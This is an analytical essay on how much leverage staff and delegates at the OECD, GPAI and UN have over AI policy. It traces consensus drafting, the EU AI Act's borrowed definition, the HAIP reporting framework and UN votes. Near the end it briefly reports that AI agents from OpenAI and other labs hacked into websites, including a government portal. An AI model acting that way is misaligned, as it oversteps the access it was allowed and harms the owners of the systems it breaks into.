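# Whether working at the OECD, GPAI or the UN gives leverage on AI policy

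## What are these bodies, and who decides what in them?

People who want to influence how governments handle advanced AI sometimes look for work in intergovernmental organisations, whose members are states. The main options are the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which now runs inside the OECD, and the United Nations. People can also work for a national ministry that sends officials to these organisations' meetings. Whether any of these jobs is worth taking depends largely on its leverage, meaning how much one person's work changes what governments or AI developers do, compared with what would have happened if someone else had held the job.

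An analyst may write a report that reaches forty governments and still have little leverage, if the next candidate on the shortlist would have written much the same report. People have leverage only where they have a real choice and someone else in the job might have chosen differently. Finding those points requires knowing who drafts, who comments and who can say no.

### The OECD and its rules

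Twenty governments signed the OECD's founding convention in December 1960. The organisation now has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies, and it produces statistics, policy comparisons and standards on nearly every area of domestic policy. Its remit excludes defence, peace and security, so it leaves military AI to other bodies.

The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) allows it to make decisions, which bind its members, and recommendations, which do not. Its main AI standard is a recommendation. Lawyers call this soft law, meaning principles, definitions and codes that are not legally binding but that governments and companies may adopt. The OECD is good at soft law. IOD PARC's *Independent External Evaluation of the OECD* (2023), the first such evaluation in the organisation's history, singled out its non-binding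 standards as a source of reputation and impact.

OECD members act by consensus, so a text passes only if no member objects. The OECD convention requires the "mutual agreement of all the Members" for decisions and recommendations, and gives each member one vote. On paper, Iceland can block a text as easily as the United States can. A government that dislikes a text but doesn't want to block it can abstain, and the text then applies to every member except that one.

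The OECD Council is the organisation's top body, with one representative from each member country and one from the European Union. Below it, the OECD counts more than 300 committees and working groups, where national officials meet their counterparts, and a secretariat of more than 3,500 staff, who do the research and drafting. The secretariat has no vote. Its head, the Secretary-General, may submit proposals to any OECD body, but the members need not take them up.

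The OECD's Digital Policy Committee is responsible for AI. In March 2022 the OECD created a Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) under the committee. Its job was to direct the committee's AI work, from reviews of national AI strategies to foresight studies. Governments nominate its delegates, and the OECD says most of them are the officials responsible for AI policy in their own countries. (An earlier group of outside experts, which worked on AI principles in 2018 and 2019, was also called AIGO.)

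### GPAI inside the OECD

GPAI began in June 2020 as a separate body, with fifteen founding members and a secretariat hosted by the OECD. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's own AI programme under the GPAI name. The OECD counted 44 member countries after the merger and 46 after Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. The 46 are the 38 OECD countries plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part.

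The present arrangement is based on a concept note that GPAI (2024) wrote in the last weeks before the merger. The description below draws on that note and on the OECD's current description in *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI Council | Ministers from all members, with senior stakeholders | Gives broad direction and endorses the Plenary's work |
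| GPAI Plenary | Officials from all members; business, unions, civil society and technical groups as observers | Approves reports, the work programme and new members; meets twice a year |
| Steering Group | Interested members, stakeholder groups, co-chairs of expert groups | Prepares proposals between Plenary meetings, without power to decide |
| Expert community | More than 500 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society | Advises and contributes to drafts |
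| OECD secretariat | Permanent staff | Researches, drafts and organises |

For someone choosing a job, the Plenary matters more than the Council. The Council's ministers meet rarely and mostly approve what officials have prepared. When they met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, under co-chairs from Singapore and Korea, they named priorities that GPAI (2026) summarised in six bullet points. These included further analysis of AI agents, a policy toolkit to help economies worldwide benefit from AI, and wider participation in the HAIP reporting framework, under which organisations voluntarily report how they apply a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI. The secretariat and the Plenary are responsible for turning such a list into projects with staff and deadlines.

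India and Brazil sit in the Plenary on what the concept note calls an equal footing with OECD members. They have the same say over the work programme, reports and who may join. Under the note, secretariat jobs were also to be open to their nationals. They pay EUR 20,000 a year, whereas members had paid EUR 54,000 towards the old GPAI secretariat. But their equal footing applies only within GPAI. Most of the partnership's money comes from the OECD's core budget, and its own budget ultimately forms part of the overall OECD budget. Every formal act of the organisation still comes from the OECD Council, where India and Brazil have no seat.

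The new Plenary has probably taken over AIGO's work, with the eight non-OECD countries added. In 2024 AIGO's Slovak chair became co-chair of the Plenary. AIGO's bureau, the small group of countries that had steered it, became part of the first Steering Group, as did GPAI's old steering committee. The title page of the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) places GPAI directly under the Digital Policy Committee, the position AIGO held as a working party. It is unclear whether AIGO still exists as a separate meeting, but this probably matters little to a prospective delegate. The Digital Policy Committee itself is still active, and approved a paper jointly with the industry committee in November 2025 (OECD, 2025).

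The UN's bodies have different tasks and are open to far more countries. The forty experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, all member states discuss policy with companies and civil society present. An earlier High-level Advisory Body advised on how the UN should organise its work on AI, and the OECD gave it written input on tasks such as horizon scanning (OECD, 2024).

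### How a text comes about

A GPAI report goes through a fixed sequence, which the concept note lays out:

1. The members agree a programme of work and a budget.
2. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
3. The Steering Group comments on the outline, and then the Plenary does.
4. The secretariat writes the full text, again in consultation with experts.
5. Delegates receive the text three weeks before a Plenary meeting. They either send it back with comments or approve and "declassify" it, which frees it for publication.
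6. The secretariat publishes it with the GPAI and OECD logos.

The process is fairly slow. Karine Perset and Luis Aranda, two members of the secretariat, wrote the paper that sets out the OECD's definition of an "AI incident", roughly an event in which an AI system causes harm. AIGO discussed versions of the paper at five meetings between November 2022 and February 2024 (Perset and Aranda, 2024). Delegates and the official business and civil society groups gave input. The Digital Policy Committee approved the paper on 14 March 2024, sixteen months after the first discussion.

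The committee did that by written procedure, without a meeting. Much consensus at the OECD is reached this way, and often it means only that nobody objected. For example, GPAI's Executive Council cleared the concept note on 26 June 2024 and sent it to ministers with a deadline of 28 June, on the understanding that no comment meant approval. Two days gave ministers little time to form a view on the partnership's governance, so the officials who had argued over the text since March had in effect settled it.

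A more ambitious text needs approval at more levels. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains the OECD AI Principles, began as a proposal from the expert group of 2018 and 2019. The responsible committee then had to agree to it, followed by the OECD Council, which adopted it in May 2019 and revised it in 2024. A research paper needs far less approval. The OECD's AI working papers carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and do not represent the official views of the OECD or of GPAI's members. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) was published under that notice. The notice gives staff more room to write about uncertain or uncomfortable matters, but it also makes the paper easy to disregard for any government that dislikes the result.

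### Five kinds of role

The secretariat drafts the text, which delegates can veto. Most of what a person can do in these bodies depends on whether they work in the secretariat or as a delegate.

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, published in February 2026, gives as its main definition several coordinated AI agents that break down tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal human supervision. The paper is descriptive and leaves the question of safeguards largely to later work. Suppose somebody had wanted it to include this invented sentence: "Governments should require independent testing of such systems before release."

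**An outside expert** can suggest the sentence and supply the evidence for it. Governments nominate most of these experts, and the secretariat invites others. Some are prominent. OECD (2025) named the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery as co-chairs of its Expert Group on AI Futures. A co-chair may also speak in the Plenary and propose items to the Steering Group, but as an observer without a vote. An expert's best chance to influence a text is early, before there is a draft to defend. The group whose proposal became the basis of the AI Principles contributed at that stage. Experts whose suggestions are not taken up have one other option, which is to run a project under a separate GPAI-affiliated label, without money from GPAI's budget, after members have had three weeks to comment.

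**A secretariat analyst** can add a sentence to a paper, and also chooses which sources to review, which definitions to compare and what to treat as settled. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, Aranda and his colleague Kasumi Sugimoto prepared the agentic AI paper and built it around the elements of the OECD's existing definition of an AI system. Sixteen delegations, about a third of the membership, provided input, including that of Saudi Arabia, which had joined GPAI only that month. The other governments may have been content with the draft, busy, or short of anyone who knew the subject, but in each case the analyst's wording stood. This is the best argument that a junior post gives leverage. The argument against it is that others can refuse anything an analyst writes under the GPAI name, and analysts who want their papers published learn to anticipate the refusals.

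**A secondee** works for the organisation temporarily, then returns to their regular employer, usually a ministry. Secondees to the secretariat do an analyst's job and have the same influence over the sentence as other analysts. The convention forbids OECD staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, so secondment doesn't suit someone who wants to act on a ministry's wishes in Paris. Secondees do see the process from the drafting side, which is useful if they later become delegates.

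**The head of division** can take the testing sentence out before any government sees it, which is also a kind of veto and leaves no trace. Senior staff also decide who works on what, and they shape the proposals members choose from when they set the next programme of work. That probably matters more than any one sentence. The current head of the AI division took up the post in January 2026, after advising on technology and security at Denmark's mission to the UN, according to the OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith* profile. A draft agenda from OECD (2026) lists her presenting the new AI Policy Toolkit straight after remarks by ministers from Costa Rica and the United Kingdom. Analysts seldom get that kind of access to ministers. But a head of division can't keep the testing sentence in if a member objects to it.

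**A national delegate** can block the sentence and can also get wording added. Late in the negotiation of the concept note, a single unnamed member asked for clarifications on equal footing and on control of the budget, and the text changed accordingly. But the veto belongs to the government, which limits the delegate's own leverage. A delegate speaks on instructions, and a successor would receive the same ones. How much this matters depends on the country. In a large ministry with settled views on AI, the delegate may do little more than relay instructions. Elsewhere, the delegate may be the official who runs the national AI strategy, and so may also write the instructions.

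If one delegation does object to the testing sentence, the others are unlikely to give up a 34-page paper over it, so the secretariat will look for wording that everyone can accept. The analyst who chooses the new wording might write, "Some governments are considering independent testing of such systems before release." That replaces the demand with a statement of fact, but it keeps the idea in print, where a ministry drafting a law can find it.

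## Has OECD and GPAI work changed the rules and practices for frontier AI?

OECD wording can end up in law. The clearest case is the European Union's AI Act, whose definition of an AI system is almost word for word the OECD's. It is much harder to show that the OECD has changed practices at the frontier developers, the few companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Several have filed public reports with the OECD on how they manage risk, but the reports largely describe what the companies were already doing.

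### The Principles and the G20

Under the OECD AI Principles of May 2019, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, secure and safe, and have someone accountable for it. In June 2019, G20 leaders endorsed AI principles based on the OECD text.

The G20 includes China, India and Russia, which had no vote at the OECD, so its adoption of the OECD wording is the best evidence that this wording reaches governments that did not negotiate it. Japan, an OECD member, chaired the G20 that year and probably had a large influence on the decision. A chair who needs a text that everyone can sign within months has good reason to pick one that more than half the members have already accepted.

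But the text these governments signed was non-binding, so they could endorse safety and transparency without changing any rules. The 2024 revision came closer to addressing concerns about frontier AI. It added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm, but included no way to check whether they can.

### The definition and the AI Act

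In November 2023 OECD members approved a revised definition of an AI system, which OECD (2024) presented as a clarification of the 2019 one. The EU adopted the AI Act the following year. The two definitions match closely:

| Element | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | "a machine-based system" | "a machine-based system" |
| Goals | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
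| How it works | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Autonomy | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy"; "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

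The definition determines which software the Act's rules on AI systems cover, and the important word in it is "infers". Suppose a company sells a hiring tool that has learned from past applications how to rank new ones. The tool is an AI system, and hiring is a high-risk use, so the company has to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight. If the tool only follows a rule somebody wrote to reject applicants without a driving licence, the company has none of these duties under the Act.

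So the definition matters a good deal to companies with borderline software, but it hardly matters to frontier developers. Any large language model would have counted as AI under every version that the negotiators discussed. The Act's special duties for the makers of such models depend on a different term, "general-purpose AI model", which the OECD definition did not supply. (EU lawyers also shorten that term to GPAI, but it has nothing to do with the partnership.)

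The EU drafts also show that wording moved in both directions between the OECD and the EU. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, used the OECD's 2019 phrase "human-defined objectives" and added "content" to the list of outputs. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, proposed a definition under which a system "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" (WSGR Data Advisor, *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act*, 2022). A European Parliament draft of 3 March 2023 already had "explicit or implicit objectives" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act*). The OECD's revision of November 2023 includes content as an output, inference, and "explicit or implicit objectives".

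The EU negotiators may have picked up some of these phrases from OECD discussions, since people in both places were working on the same problem. The published texts don't show who thought of what first, but they do show that the EU didn't simply copy a definition the OECD had written.

### Did the OECD change anyone's mind?

Twenty-two of the EU's 27 member countries also belong to the OECD, so when the EU adopted the OECD definition, it was largely adopting words that its own governments had helped negotiate and could have blocked. We can't tell from the matching texts whether the OECD negotiations changed those governments' views or only recorded views they already held.

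It is generally hard to show that an international body changed a government's policy. Doing so requires an example of a government that wanted a different policy before the discussions, or of a similar government that stayed out of them and chose differently. Neither is easy to find for OECD and GPAI work on frontier AI.

A better argument for the OECD is that it helped members of the European Parliament agree on a definition of AI, whether or not it changed anyone's mind. They disagreed about how much the definition should cover. Left-of-centre politicians wanted a broad one, according to Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*, while a narrower one suited conservative groups better. They settled on wording close to the OECD's, which several political groups and a number of industry bodies had asked for, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune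 their position ahead of a vote*. The OECD text came from outside the parties, and it offered companies the prospect of one definition across many countries.

This influence was real but modest. Without the OECD, Parliament would still have agreed on a definition, though perhaps later and covering slightly different systems. Individual leverage was probably concentrated among the few people who drafted and negotiated the wording in 2018–19 and again in 2023. An official who got the word "infers" included or excluded could have affected many makers of ordinary business software, but no frontier developer.

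### A questionnaire for AI companies

The second example targets frontier developers directly. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That December, its digital ministers adopted a package that included a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, such as identifying risks and reporting on them publicly. It had no monitoring at first. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* recounts that in 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to devise some. The job went to the OECD rather than GPAI, which was still a separate body.

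The secretariat designed a questionnaire. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested it between July and September 2024, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the American advocacy group CAIDP. The OECD launched the HAIP reporting framework in February 2025, with 39 questions in seven sections. It launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after another pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new form distinguishes model developers from companies that build applications or only use AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it (OECD, 2026). It also covers AI agents, and the OECD simplified it to make it easier for small companies to complete.

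An organisation can report if it is based in an OECD or GPAI country, or in one that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. China fits none of these categories, so Chinese developers can't take part. Companies from the United Arab Emirates can't either, although their government belongs to the group of countries that supports the Hiroshima process.

The OECD does not verify what companies write in their reports. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The secretariat may also ask privately for supporting information. The OECD may delist an organisation whose report turns out to be inaccurate, but somebody outside the OECD would normally have to discover the inaccuracy.

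### Who has reported

Organisations published 25 reports in 2025. Another 31 submitted reports between June and September 2026, and the OECD list shows four more from November. The list gives this picture for the better-known model developers:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
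| Amazon | Yes | No, though it pledged to |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, though it pledged to |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Google is marked "probably" because one American entry in each year has no company name. The unnamed 2025 entry is dated 18 April, the same date as Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), so it is Google's. The unnamed 2026 entry is most likely Google's too.

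This is decent participation for a voluntary scheme, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all returned for a second round. But the scheme can't do much about the companies that stay away, and those may well be the ones whose practices outsiders would most like to see.

The other names on the list are more varied and include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea. Nine of the 31 reports from summer 2026 came from French organisations, and none did in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris, so French officials probably did some recruiting. Japan, which started the process, supplied nine of the 25 reports in 2025. A national ministry seems able to bring in companies from its own country, which the secretariat may find harder to do from Paris.

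More than 50 organisations promised in May to use the new reporting form, but only about 20 of them had appeared on the list by late November. Others may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions all year and has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

### What companies and readers get from it

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest outside evaluation in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework, filled it in or followed it from outside. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group, so the responses don't represent AI companies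 in general. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out.

The study found that filling in the form can help a company's staff work out who is responsible for what, notice gaps and bring scattered policies together. This is plausible, because someone has to gather the answers from across the company, but outsiders can't easily observe these effects. The survey asked companies whether the process had encouraged changes to their internal policies, the most important question here, but the study gives no figure for the answers.

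The reports were less useful to readers. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Most answers were general. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave results such as error rates, and often did not make clear whether a practice was in place or only planned. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some large developers under heavy public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, and referred readers to documents they had already published.

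The form also did not specify which readers companies should write for, although customers, researchers, regulators and other developers want different things from a report. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Bogen and colleagues recommended that governments count good reports in a company's favour when they buy or fund AI, which would give companies a reason to report well.

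Version 2.0 addresses some of these complaints. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice. The answers still depend on each company's honesty and on how much it chooses to disclose.

### What the reports add to existing disclosure

Frontier developers already publish a lot about risk elsewhere. Anthropic's 2025 report is ten pages long and refers readers to the company's own page of voluntary commitments. Google's 28-page report is fuller. It explains how the company tests its models and what its Frontier Safety Framework requires when a model comes close to a dangerous capability, but Google had already published that framework separately.

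The order of events also makes it hard to credit the G7 code or the OECD form with these practices. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its models, in September 2023, three months before the G7 ministers adopted their package. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, provides for published risk reports and external review, which the OECD scheme does not require.

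Other developers wrote similar policies after a different meeting, the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after it, according to Papadatos (2025), of the research group SaferAI. The frameworks scored poorly by the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On 65 criteria, the best scored 34%, the worst 8% and the median 18%. This leaves plenty of room for an outside body to push for more. The HAIP framework is not designed to do that because it gives no scores, and researchers in Tokyo met objections when they suggested scoring or ranking the reports.

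Lawmakers can put more pressure on AI companies than the OECD can, since a company that ignores the OECD loses at most a listing on a website. As Papadatos noted, new legislation has begun to build the companies' own frameworks into reporting requirements. For example, a 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document their models, and those whose models pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks. Companies that ignore these duties can face penalties.

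The reply from the OECD's side is that the framework complements such laws. OECD (2026) described the aim as interoperability, so that a company can use much the same material for several sets of rules. *Bridging frameworks*, a blog post by two authors that the OECD published but did not adopt as its official view, makes this argument in more detail. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. It found that 80% of the OECD's questions touch on EU requirements, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly.

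That is a little under half of all the questions. The overlap lets a company's compliance staff reuse their work, but it also makes the reports weaker evidence of OECD influence, since they add less to what the company must prepare anyway. The remaining difference is that anyone can read a HAIP report, while documents shown to a regulator can stay private.

The framework probably adds most for companies that are not frontier developers and publish little about how they use AI. Of the 31 organisations that reported in summer 2026, 26 build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of those described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight said they assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, not just the model. A ministry writing guidance on agents would find these figures useful, even though the sample is small and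 self-selected.

A secretariat analyst may have the most leverage over companies when deciding what the form asks, such as whether to include questions about agents. A good question gets dozens of organisations to answer it publicly, but if the question is vague, they can just say that they have a policy. Bogen and colleagues blamed some of the weak answers in 2025 on questions that asked whether a company did something without asking how. But analysts can't ask whatever they like. The OECD drew up the original form with advice from leading AI developers, and a developer can stop reporting if it finds a new question too awkward.

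## How far do consensus and membership limit the influence?

Consensus and limited membership make it very hard for the OECD or GPAI to agree on anything that would restrict frontier developers. The United States, where most of these companies are based, can block a text in either body, and China belongs to neither. Both countries belong to the UN, whose General Assembly can decide by vote but can't make either comply. These limits matter much less for definitions, scientific evidence and draft texts, so the case for working in such bodies rests mostly on those.

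### Why consensus produces mild texts

Suppose GPAI's 46 members are discussing how long before release a developer should show its safety tests to a regulator. Forty would accept sixty days, five would accept thirty, and one objects to any fixed period. Sixty days would easily win a vote. Under consensus, the members are more likely to agree that developers should share relevant results "in a timely manner", which the forty find weak but the objector can accept.

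In practice a lone objector sometimes gives way, in return for a concession elsewhere or because a non-binding text isn't worth a quarrel. But on frontier AI the objector is likely to be the country where the developers are based. That country's agreement matters most, and it also has the strongest reason to object, because its companies would bear most of the cost of a delay while every member would benefit from safer models.

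Admitting more countries usually makes agreement harder, because each new member adds a possible veto. But it can make agreement easier when an existing member objects mainly because a rival is outside the group, which is partly true of the United States. President Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected wide-reaching international governance of AI, warning that it could hold the country back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). A rule that also covered Chinese developers would weaken that objection, but the OECD can't offer one because China isn't a member.

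### Would voting work better?

The UN General Assembly can vote when its members fail to reach consensus. They were due to approve a declaration on pandemic preparedness by consensus on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few others objected. The Assembly passed the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to three, as Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reported. The objections delayed the declaration by 17 days, whereas at the OECD they could have blocked it.

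The vote didn't commit the United States to anything. A body that decides by majority can adopt a stronger text than one that needs consensus, but it loses the countries that vote against it. That may be acceptable for pandemics, where 153 governments can do a lot without the others, but it isn't for frontier AI if most of the developers are in the country that votes no.

The lack of power to compel governments is a more basic problem than the decision rule, because even a binding OECD decision on AI would apply to the United States only if the United States agreed to it.

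The United States has much stronger tools of its own. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to supply advanced American AI chips through data centres in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. Having the same say as the United States in GPAI's Plenary gives Singapore and Brazil no say over the chips.

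### What the United States and China want

Trump stated the American position on AI regulation on 19 November 2026, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle" AI, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) gives the same words and attributes them to White House press pool reports. Hürriyet Daily News has "globalist" instead of "robust".

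Either version rules out a binding international agreement on frontier AI, so the difference matters less here than for American domestic law, where a president could oppose "globalist" rules and still accept strict national ones.

Neither version rules out voluntary work. Trump also said that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, and IANS noted that the circulated remarks named no specific rule to withdraw. While Trump was in office, GPAI's ministers chose AI agents as a priority in February 2026, and the OECD launched its new HAIP form in May. The administration seems willing to tolerate analysis and voluntary reporting. Secretariat staff can still do a good deal within those bounds, but a proposal for mandatory testing would probably fail.

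China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI. The United States joined GPAI in 2020 partly to build a coalition that would isolate China, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024).

China wants the UN to be the main forum instead. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said so in July 2026 and called for more help for countries that lack AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Jia also defended "digital sovereignty", meaning every country's right to choose AI products without taking sides. That is at least as much an argument for buying Chinese technology as one about safety.

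At the Shenzhen meeting, President Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If the two governments ever want common limits, they can negotiate them directly. The OECD might then help with definitions or reporting, but its members would have played little part in the main decision.

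### GPAI before the merger

An international body can also fail for more ordinary reasons, as GPAI did in its first four years. Canada proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. France took up the idea, and every G7 country except the United States supported it. When the United States later joined, the body took a different name because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC. The United States also backed placing the secretariat at the OECD.

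The Brookings commentary identifies three problems with what followed, one of which was control. Two centres, CEIMIA in Montreal and INRIA in Paris, oversaw the working groups and brought their experts together. The groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation (OECD, 2026). Other member countries saw Canada and France running the substantive work and felt little ownership of it. Even the OECD, which hosted the secretariat, had no clear way to contribute.

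GPAI also had funding problems, because governments find it nearly impossible to pay for a centre that belongs to another government and because it had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty led to high staff turnover. Brookings estimated that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That is modest by the standards of AI spending, but someone has to take it from another budget.

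The most serious problem was that members and experts disagreed about what GPAI was for. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries had insisted from the start that policy should be left to government officials, meeting at places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts became frustrated and produced little useful work. Over the same years, the OECD and its own experts produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and the beginnings of a method for tracking incidents.

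The merger of July 2024 gave GPAI a steadier budget and a direct route into the OECD's committees. The centres survived the merger, and there are now three, in Canada, France and Japan, which run applied projects with national funding, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. Brookings predicted two months after the announcement that the merger would solve GPAI's problems, so the prediction is weaker evidence than the account of what had gone wrong.

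The consensus rule caused none of these three problems, and a better design could have avoided most of them. They still matter to a job-seeker. An expert in a GPAI working group in 2021 could do excellent work and have almost no way to influence a government decision, while a less prominent analyst at the OECD could work on a definition that was later written into law.

### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

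The UN is the obvious alternative for anyone who thinks China has to take part. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution in 2025 and also gave the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI its mandate. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with about 1,500 participants. *National Business Daily*, a Chinese outlet, listed four priorities in its report on the opening (2026): AI's opportunities and effects, capacity building, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

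The Dialogue produced general appeals and no rules. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called for an inclusive system of AI governance and for a move from abstract ethics to implementation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially children's safety. But the Dialogue's purpose was discussion, and 1,500 people could hardly have negotiated a treaty in two days. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to a Chinese-language roundup by Xinhua's Wang Lu and Chen Junxia (2026).

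Even the UN's role in these discussions is now in dispute. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, voted on a Russian draft resolution. Under the draft, the Assembly would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development. The draft also addressed support for the Panel and the Dialogue. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported these positions:

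| Government | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | For | The draft creates no duplicate processes |
| Mexico | For | Supports it, but wants the existing mandates of the Panel and Dialogue respected |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries have no secured funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue |
| United States | Against | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches |
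| European Union | Against | The draft departs from an earlier commitment and pre-empts a separate UN process |
| United Kingdom | Against | The text lacks consensus |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |

Reports of the vote don't say which way China went, although *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes China as a leading advocate of UN-centred regulation. Several objections were about procedure, and Russia's sponsorship can't have helped, so the 57 governments can't all be counted as opponents of the Panel.

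Still, this draft put no limits on any AI company, and fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for it. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reported that the US supported a Chinese resolution on access to AI, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. Even mild texts seem to have become harder to agree on since then.

### Thirteen years of talks on weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement, show how slowly governments can move towards international rules. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for these weapons, after 13 years of discussion according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). They gave themselves two years and left open whether the rules will be binding.

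These talks run by consensus. *'Killer robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, opposed this. The result looks much like the invented example of the sixty-day rule, in which a large majority got a text that the few most affected countries could accept. Negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that the deal was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function.

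Weapons are an unusually hard case because governments are being asked to limit their own armed forces. Members can reach consensus much faster when they have less to lose, as with the OECD AI Principles, which took less than a year and a half. But negotiating binding limits on frontier AI would probably be more like the weapons talks, since governments increasingly see advanced AI as a source of national power. If it took even a third as long as those talks, the rules would arrive several generations of models too late.

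### What these bodies can still do

One reply to the sceptics is that a slow body can have a text ready when governments suddenly want one. The G20's use of the OECD Principles and the European Parliament's use of the OECD definition are some evidence for this. In both cases the work began before anyone knew exactly how it would be used.

A serious incident could create similar demand for rules on frontier AI. Hürriyet Daily News reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other AI labs later reported similar incidents. After a worse case, governments might want a shared definition of an AI agent, a standard format for reporting incidents and a list of tests to require. The OECD already has versions of the first two. An analyst who had worked out the tests in advance could have a lot of influence, even if no government wanted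 them at the time.

No government has yet adopted a limit on frontier developers from an OECD text. Governments might prefer to copy a law that already works somewhere, such as California's or the EU's. A text agreed by consensus may also be too vague to use in an emergency. Working papers that members don't have to endorse are probably better sources.

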